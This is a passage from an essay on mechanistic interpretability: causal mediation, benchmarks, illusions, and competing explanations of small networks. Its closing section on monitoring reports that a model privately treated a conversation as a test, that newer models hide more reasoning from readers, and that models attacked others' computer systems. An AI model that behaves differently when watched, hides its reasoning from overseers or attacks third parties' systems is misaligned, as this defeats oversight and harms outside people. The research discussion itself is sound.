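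### Layers, heads, neurons or directions

Mueller and colleagues judge mediators by four criteria. A good set of mediators is *sparse* (it uses little of the network), *general* (it covers a wide range of inputs), *selective* (it affects the phenomenon and little else) and *faithful* to the original network. If the aim is to explain a behaviour to people, the mediators should also be understandable.

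| Mediator | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | Few to test; general; native to the network | Neither sparse nor selective |
| Attention heads | Few to test; show how information moves between words | Nearly all have several roles; other heads can compensate for a missing one |
| Neurons | Sparse; easy to list and test | Often respond to unrelated things, so seldom selective |
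| Directions | Sparse, selective and often understandable | Infinitely many; finding them takes training, which can reduce faithfulness |

In the extreme case, swapping an entire layer only reproduces the other input's output, as in the exclusive-or networks. Layers are still useful for narrowing down where to look.

Groups of heads or neurons can capture what no single one does, but there are too many groups to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups. Vig and colleagues therefore built their groups by repeatedly adding whichever head increased the effect most, a method that can miss the best group.

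Directions cannot be listed, so researchers use training to find them. A *supervised* search starts from a hypothesis about which variable the network uses. For example, *distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains a rotation of a layer's activations until swapping certain coordinates changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. If the search fails, researchers learn little about what is wrong with the hypothesis. An unsupervised method, such as a sparse autoencoder, needs no hypothesis, but researchers must then test which of the directions it finds affect the behaviour.

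Researchers studying a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello found that it represents pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's", so the label for each piece switches every turn. Earlier work had looked for a record of which squares held black and white pieces, a reasonable hypothesis that turned out to be wrong.

Mueller and colleagues therefore suggest different mediators for different aims: unsupervised directions for explaining a behaviour from scratch, supervised searches over several dimensions for testing a hypothesis, and heads, neurons or layers for finding where to edit a model. Even for editing, a large indirect effect isn't always a good guide. They cite Hase and others, who found that the places where a model seems to store a fact are not always the best places to change it.

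### A common test

At first, most of these methods had been tested only by their inventors. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark so that researchers could compare the methods on the same tasks. One task is *indirect object identification*, in which a model must continue a sentence such as "After Ana and Tom arrived, Tom handed a key to" with "Ana". The others are multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions and arithmetic. The language models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1.

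The first half of the benchmark is about circuits. A method proposes circuits of several sizes, starting with 0.1 per cent of the network's connections. The benchmark then gives everything outside the circuit its value from a *counterfactual* input, usually one with a different right answer, and calculates

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer, and "empty" means that every component has its counterfactual value. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the proposed circuit, f is 6/8, or 0.75. f can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that lower m.

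The benchmark therefore reports two scores. The first averages f over circuit sizes and is higher for circuits that do the task well. The second averages the distance between f and 1 and is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes. Likewise, the ten heads in the gender-bias study might together be a good circuit by the first standard but a poor one by the second.

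In November 2025, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published results from a competition on the benchmark. This table gives a selection of their scores for distance from the full model, where 0 is best:

| How the method scores connections | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
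| One slope, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| One slope, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Slopes averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Slopes averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Averaging the slope helps a great deal in Qwen-2.5 on the naming task, as the ReLU example would suggest. On the science questions, however, one version of averaging does much worse than using a single slope. Methods that use average values do poorly throughout the table, but the test replaces components with counterfactual values, which favours methods that also used counterfactual values in their search.

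The best competition entry combined several scoring methods. On the naming task in GPT-2 small, it raised the first score (how well circuits do the task) to 2.43, from 1.85 for the best single slope-based method. Testing each connection exactly, one at a time, gave 2.30. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, exact testing scored 1.21, well above the methods that use one slope but below the 1.63 of those that average slopes. The effect of changing one connection alone may be a poor guide to its effect as part of a group.

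The second half of the benchmark tests methods for finding a particular variable. Each method recodes the activations and chooses coordinates, and the benchmark checks whether swapping those coordinates changes the output as a simple causal model predicts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS did best and that sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

This is serious evidence against sparse autoencoders, but DAS had an advantage because it trains on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores. An autoencoder trains only to reconstruct activations, without any information about the variable in question. The benchmark therefore shows which method to use for testing a hypothesis, but not how well either would help someone who doesn't have one. An earlier study by Marks and others found that circuits made of autoencoder features needed fewer components than circuits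 made of neurons to reach the same faithfulness.

One team in the competition scored even higher on finding variables by using low-dimensional, non-linear recodings. It is much less clear whether a better score from a more flexible recoding reveals more about the network.

### When another component takes over

Removing an important component can have little effect. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects and found a few attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they disabled all of these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little took over the copying. Researchers call this effect *self-repair* and the substitute heads *backup heads*.

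An invented example shows how this misleads a search. Let x be 1 if the right name is in the text, and let head A copy it. Head B copies the name only if A hasn't:

A = x  
B = x(1 − A)  
y = A + B

When x is 1, A alone makes y equal 1. If we then set A to 0, B becomes 1 and y doesn't change, so A seems to have no effect. But if we start with x = 0 and set A to the value it has when x is 1, y rises from 0 to 1. The indirect effect through A is therefore the whole effect when x changes from 0 to 1, and zero when x changes from 1 to 0. Patching in both directions would reveal A's role.

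We could also set A to 0 while holding B at its original value of 0, which lowers y to 0. Philosophers call this situation *preemption*, in which one cause acts before a backup can, and holding the backup fixed is a standard way to identify the actual cause. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which component is the backup. Researchers can hold everything after A fixed and measure only what A writes directly to the output, but this leaves out A's usual effects through later layers. Disabling A and B together also works, but it requires searching through groups of components again.

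Rushing and Nanda reported in 2024 that, on ordinary text, other components usually restore only part of a disabled head's contribution, and that some of this self-repair comes from the way the last layer rescales its input. So ordinary patching probably underestimates the contributions of many heads but still detects them.

### A direction that works by another route

The opposite mistake is also possible, because changing a direction can have the predicted effect although the network doesn't use that direction. Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described this as an "interpretability illusion" in a paper presented in 2024. A network with three hidden units and one input is enough to produce it:

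h₁ = x  
h₂ = 0  
h₃ = x  
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network outputs y = x, and x affects y only through h₃. Unit h₁ also carries x, but nothing depends on it. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero.

Suppose someone searches only h₁ and h₂ and settles on their sum as the variable that carries x. For x = 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), so the sum is 1. For x = 3, the sum is 3. Patching the sum from 1 to 3 without changing the difference h₁ − h₂ means raising both units by 1, which gives (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for x = 3. The patch takes information from h₁, which has no influence on the output, and sends it through h₂, which is normally dormant, even though the result seems to show that the sum carries x to the output.

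A further test reveals the mistake by removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output, then patching along what remains. If the direction mediates the effect, patching should still work. Here, removing h₁ leaves only h₂, which is zero for both inputs, so patching it does nothing.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include some of the developers of DAS, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations also satisfy it, so using it as a test would rule out explanations that its authors accept. They also attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but it doesn't change the result in the three-unit network, where the diagonal direction gives perfect control over y even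 though the network doesn't use that direction to get from x to y.

Also, no input produces the patched state (2, 1, 1), since every natural state has the form (x, 0, x). Grant and colleagues, who devised the exclusive-or network while studying such *divergent* states, found that common interventions often produce them. They consider a divergence harmless if it has no effect on later layers, as would be the case if only h₁ had an unusual value, and harmful if it activates a dormant path, as h₂ does here. Taking each new value from a real input isn't enough to prevent divergence, as the exclusive-or network showed, so they add a penalty during the search to keep patched states close to natural ones.

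### Matching any network to any algorithm

All the alignments so far use linear recodings, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any reversible recoding of each layer. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
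- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values some input could produce, which are the ones researchers normally test.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, that each input produces its own state. The state then identifies the input, so a complicated enough recoding can look up the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the recoding can choose a state that gives the output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The recoding itself then carries out the algorithm. The difference network for exclusive-or breaks the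 second assumption because it has the same hidden state for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no recoding could find AND there.

Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

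Their experiments include networks that don't solve the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and an algorithm for indirect object identification with one internal variable, which records the order of the names. They trained non-linear recodings and counted how often a swap had the result that the algorithm predicts. In untrained models of every size, every swap did. The recodings also matched the algorithm, though less exactly, to the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, neither of which learns the task.

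They got similar results with a small network for a *hierarchical equality* task. The network receives two pairs of objects and must distinguish cases where both pairs match or neither does from cases where only one does. Earlier work with linear recodings had suggested that the intermediate comparisons were easier to find in the first layers than in the last. With non-linear recodings, that difference disappeared, and even an untrained network gave the predicted result more than 80 per cent of the time.

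Linear recodings were more informative. In the largest Pythia model, the linear match improved during training roughly as the model's performance did. But the match was sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear recoding may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say they find the linear results intuitively more convincing but can't formally justify preferring them. Their dilemma is that researchers who insist on linear recodings may miss variables that a network encodes in other ways, but without that restriction they can find almost anything.

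Testing on new material partly solves this problem. When the training and test sentences had different names, the non-linear recoding failed, which suggests that it had memorized facts about particular names. The theorem guarantees that a suitable recoding exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that the learned version would work on other inputs. The benchmark's private test for this task also uses new names, so a method can't succeed by memorizing the old ones alone.

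### Control without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to an older debate about when a physical system implements a computation. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states is enough, implementation is trivial. David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. The theorem shows that causal relations aren't enough either if nothing limits the mapping.

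They accept this result and separate implementation from explanation. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some recoding, however strange, makes interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the algorithm. Such a recoding would let someone change one of the algorithm's variables without changing the others, but a true statement about implementation may still explain very little.

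The hierarchical equality task illustrates this. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair of objects matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. Suppose a circuit instead calculates the answer D₂ from all four objects in a single step, and has a side unit D₁ that is 1 if the first pair matches but doesn't affect the answer. A reversible recoding turns this circuit into the two-step algorithm by setting B₁ to D₁, and B₂ to 1 when D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise.

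However, D₁ does not mediate anything in the circuit. To "set B₁", someone would have to rewire D₂ so that it no longer depends on the first pair. Most people would hesitate to say that the circuit solves the task by comparing two comparisons. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this hesitation to our sense of what makes a good explanation.

They consider several restrictions that would rule such cases out:

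- The recoding could have to be linear. A simple rotation was enough to find the two comparisons in a trained network, and they know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding. But small recurrent networks do have such encodings, so the restriction can't hold for every network.
- The recoding could have to pick out "natural" states or parts, which requires a theory of what makes them natural.
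- The variables could have to represent something according to an independent theory of representation, one that doesn't rely only on causal role.

None of these restrictions follows from the interventionist account of explanation, because we can already use the strange recodings to answer every what-if question about the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard instead appeal to prediction, arguing that an algorithm is likely to predict what a system will do with new inputs, or after more training, only if its variables are "native to how the system works". If a child solves the task by comparing two comparisons, we can expect the child to cope when arrows replace the faces on the cards. A recoding built to fit the old cards gives us no reason to expect this.

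The reply is convincing about what the theorem leaves out, but it gives no way to recognize a native variable in advance. It also brings the causal account closer to the New Mechanists, who have always wanted to know whether a proposed part is one of the system's own parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the mappings in the theorem are hard to find in practice, since even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. That is true for one of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the equality task, but not for the others, and certainly not for the naming task.

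Some evidence suggests that linear recodings find variables that are useful for prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study in which Jing Huang and others used such variables to predict whether a model would be right on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price falls between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The variables helped with these predictions, including in cases that could mislead other prediction methods.

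## What experiments can establish about a network's mechanism

The recodings in Sutter and colleagues' theorem can be so complicated that few researchers would propose them as explanations. Méloux and colleagues found much more ordinary rival explanations. They trained networks so small that they could list almost all the candidate explanations, then counted how many passed the field's usual tests.

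### Forty-five thousand explanations

Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes exclusive-or (XOR). An explanation had to name the logic gates the network uses, such as AND and OR, and the neurons that compute them. The researchers searched in two orders:

- *Circuit first.* They ran every possible piece of the network on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, in every way that fitted its activations. The circuits had 535.8 labellings each on average, or about 45,500 in total.
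- *Algorithm first.* They took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons where interchange interventions always had the result that the formula predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, not counting those that a broader match already covered. Both formulas had some.

In a wider set of experiments, as the size of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the algorithm-first median rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, though only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits.

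Duplicating a unit can increase the number of acceptable labellings, as the counting network from the XOR examples shows. Its unit h₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, so a threshold can turn it into OR (anything above 0) or AND (only 2). Méloux and colleagues require the labels in one layer to determine the label in the next. AND fails this test because h₁ and h₂ would then have the same labels for (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have different outputs. If we add a unit h₃ that duplicates h₁, and the output takes half of its count from each, at least one copy must be labelled OR, but the other can have either label. This gives three acceptable labellings instead of one, and two of them give different labels to identical units.

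So some of the 45,500 explanations may reflect a permissive test more than a real choice between algorithms. Gauderis and colleagues require a description to let someone reconstruct what a unit computes, and both labels fail this standard because h₁ counts. Some competing explanations may also be true together. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can contain two copies of an algorithm.

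These objections don't remove the problem. Explanatory pluralism doesn't either, because the researchers kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed. They also found that preferring the smallest circuit or the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Both search orders draw on both accounts of mechanistic explanation. The circuit-first order resembles explanation by parts, since researchers find a working piece of the network and then study what each part does. But in large networks, they usually choose the piece by mediation analysis. In the algorithm-first order, researchers first divide the task into steps, which is functional decomposition, and then test mediators by intervention.

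Whether a search starts from the algorithm or the circuit, a match between operations and structures is also weaker evidence than it was in cell biology, where different researchers identified the two separately. An algorithm-first search selects neurons because they match the formula, and a circuit-first search selects labels because they fit the neurons.

### A clock or a pizza

With a slightly harder task, researchers can work out in advance how two algorithms should differ. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Many of these networks represent the numbers as points around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, which works modulo 12.

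One algorithm adds angles. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three o'clock is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. A network that has only the sines and cosines of the angles must multiply them to do this:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Neel Nanda and others had already described this "clock" algorithm. Zhong and colleagues proposed that other networks use a "pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 12 and 1 also lies at 15 degrees, but close to the edge. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195 degrees. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The network can treat the two halves of the line alike using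 only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

The pizza algorithm works poorly on pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

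Each network gives every possible answer c a score. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle, the two algorithms should produce these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))  
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer has the highest score in both cases, but the pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention always gave both numbers the same weight. Both learned the task perfectly. Three measurements separated them:

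| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging a and nudging b | 99% | 33% |
| How little the correct answer's score depends on a − b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The first row tests for multiplication. If a network only adds the two vectors, a small change to either has the same effect on the score, whereas if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The fixed-attention network fits the pizza algorithm on all three measurements. When the researchers kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

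The causal account can easily accommodate these interventions and statistics. But the researchers chose them because multiplying and averaging have different consequences, so they had to start with a claim about activities. The two algorithms also don't cover every case. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments placed the numbers on circles, and some networks seemed to mix the clock and the pizza.

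### The same two networks, two years later

Later work questions whether the two kinds of network use different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at a regular spacing, which narrows the answer to a few candidates, and several groups with different spacings leave only one. In the published pizza network, for example, one group has a spacing of 59/15, or about 3.9, so a neuron that responds strongly to some number also responds to the numbers about 4 above and below it. The groups in a clock network look much the same.

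Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the first layer of neurons after attention. Before ReLU, each neuron's value is close to cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ), where α and β are the angles of the two numbers and training sets φ and ψ. If φ and ψ are equal, then

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ) = (cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ

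Every neuron in the group then depends on only two quantities, cos α + cos β and sin α + sin β, which give the pizza's midpoint. A group in the pizza network had this form, as expected, but so did one in the clock network. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. In hundreds of newly trained networks, φ and ψ followed nearly the same distribution with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two designs implement the same algorithm.

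This is strong evidence against one part of the clock account, the claim that attention multiplies the inputs and places their sum on a circle before the first neurons operate. It is weaker evidence that the two networks work identically, because they still responded very differently to nudges. The two results may be compatible, because the geometry comes from the 3,481 pairs of whole numbers, while a nudge moves a number's vector to a place where no whole number lies. Similarly, the XOR network with a threshold unit and the one with a multiplying unit agreed on every ordinary input but differed on fractional ones.

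### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. The method assumes that changing components outside a network's circuit doesn't change its algorithm. It makes such changes to produce variants of each network, then compares activations, ignoring differences that a linear recoding would remove. If a network is consistently closer to its own variants than to the other network, the pair scores near 0. If neither is consistently closer, the pair scores near 1.

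The researchers tested this on 600 transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the transformers from six hand-written algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The method also worked on language models that identify indirect objects. The average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits.

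This could save much work, because an explanation of a small Pythia model might also apply to one nearly 20 times larger. But the problem that Méloux and colleagues found still applies. To produce variants, someone must first decide which components lie outside the circuit, and for a network with 85 working circuits there are 85 possible answers. The score also depends on how similar the activations are, and networks can use similar activations differently, as the dispute about the clock suggests.

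### From information to organization

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several conclusions that researchers often run together. They draw on neuroscience, where the same confusions arose earlier. The last column of this table compares their steps with what mediation tests can do:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Can a mediation test supply it? |
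|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Someone can read it from the activations | No test of mediation is needed |
| The network uses the information | Changing it changes later steps or the output | Yes |
| A component is causally relevant | Disabling or patching it changes the behaviour | Yes |
| The component has a particular role | Results that rule out other accounts of what it does | Only with a hypothesis about its activity |
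| The roles are organized in a particular way | Combined interventions that show which roles depend on which | In part |

A system can contain information without using it. When someone looks at an object, researchers can read its category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will classify it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

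Showing that a component is causally relevant doesn't establish what it does. When researchers briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, so the immediate effect overstates what the region contributes. In neural networks, self-repair can cause the opposite error, because other components compensate for the one removed and the effect understates its contribution. In both cases, the measured effect depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

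Hu and colleagues advise researchers who want to establish a component's role to state the operation they think it performs, and to predict what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. New Mechanists would call such an operation an activity. For example, patching the neurons of a modular addition network would show that they carry information about the sum, whichever algorithm the network used. To find out how the network combines the two numbers, researchers had to propose that it uses multiplication and predict the effects of nudges.

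Interventions can reveal a good deal about how a network is organized. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity builds up in a motor area on both sides of its brain. In a 2016 study, researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover in time for the movement. Each side can therefore maintain the plan by itself and restore the other. A causal graph with two variables and arrows in both directions could represent this result, but someone first had to treat the two sides as parts with the same role and think to silence them together as well as separately.

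Hu and colleagues allow for repeating these steps, because the choice of component is itself a hypothesis that later results may show to be wrong. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different individual features that span the same directions. In that case, the shared set of directions is a better candidate for explanation than any one feature.

### Which claims the evidence supports

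Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the kind of evidence they need, using three levels that Judea Pearl introduced. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- *Association.* Some activations predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer produces it.
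- *Intervention.* Changing those activations makes the model refuse more often on the prompts tested. This doesn't make them *the* mechanism of refusal, or show that the change will work against new ways of tricking the model.
- *Counterfactual.* On one particular prompt, where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse. This explains a single case and says nothing about other prompts.

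Evidence at one level doesn't support claims at the next, but Joshi and colleagues think that published work often makes such claims anyway. A sparse autoencoder describes activations compactly, which is an association, but researchers present its features as the model's own concepts. Disabling a circuit shows the effect of disabling it in that particular way, but researchers conclude that the behaviour happens in that circuit. The 85 working circuits are a good reason to doubt the second conclusion.

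Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims are mostly impossible to verify without specially controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a precisely stated change to a network's activations, because anyone with access to the network can rerun the prompt with that change and see what happens. The difficulty is translating ordinary concepts into activations. To test whether the model would have refused "if it had recognized the request as harmful", we have to know which activations amount to recognizing harm.

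Even the right kind of evidence may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the evidence can't distinguish, instead of choosing one. Suppose that in all the available texts, sentiment changes only when the topic does. A method might then find a variable that carries both, but no analysis of those texts could separate them. The solution is to collect texts in which one changes without the other. Similarly, clean swaps couldn't distinguish the two descriptions of the counting network, but breaking a unit gave a reason to prefer one.

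### Steering, predicting and monitoring

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that having many valid explanations may be harmless if they all serve that purpose.

*Steering* a behaviour requires an intervention that works. If two incompatible explanations imply the same change and the change succeeds, nobody needs to choose between them. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used a similar argument to defend distributed alignment search against the criticism that it produces illusions, arguing that its results still allow prediction and control. But association alone doesn't reliably show which interventions will work. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which a simple classifier could read a concept accurately from a direction, yet pushing the activations along that direction didn't reliably change the behaviour. Steering also requires tests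 for side effects, because an intervention can change more than its target.

*Predicting* what a network will do on new inputs is more demanding, since rival explanations that fit every tested input may give different predictions for the next one. Knowing the activity helps here. If a network averages two points on a circle, it should be less accurate on pairs that are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. The ordinary-attention network showed no such pattern. A list of the neurons that mediate the answer would not have predicted which pairs would fail.

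Monitoring a network for a hidden property may require only a reliable association. Brain imaging, for example, relies on blood flow, which is a side effect of mental work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to turn the description back into the activation. They used the descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, although its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. An unfaithful replacement for part of a network could mislead someone studying how the network computes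 and still help detect a hidden property. But monitoring can fail if the side effect stops accompanying its cause, especially if further training changes the network.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its output may miss more. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

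Another reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on other people's computer systems. Investigation requires more than monitoring does, because investigators want to know whether the model would have acted differently without some feature of the situation. That is a counterfactual claim about one episode, and they can test it by rerunning the episode with that feature changed, without a full account of how the network works. The new priorities therefore still depend on causal evidence, but for narrower claims.

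The update is good evidence about what the team expects to be useful soon, but weaker evidence about whether complete explanation is possible, because urgent problems would justify the same choice whether or not it is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar decision a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress.

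Others have become more hopeful about complete explanation. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports that most neurons can now be understood in models with up to trillions of parameters, and argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent are in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture. If this holds up, the network's own neurons would be much better candidates for the mechanism's parts than most researchers have assumed, and there would be less need for dictionaries that can split features in many ways. That would settle which components to study, but researchers would still have to find out what each neuron contributes and how the neurons work together. Cammarata recommends large-scale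 experiments for this.
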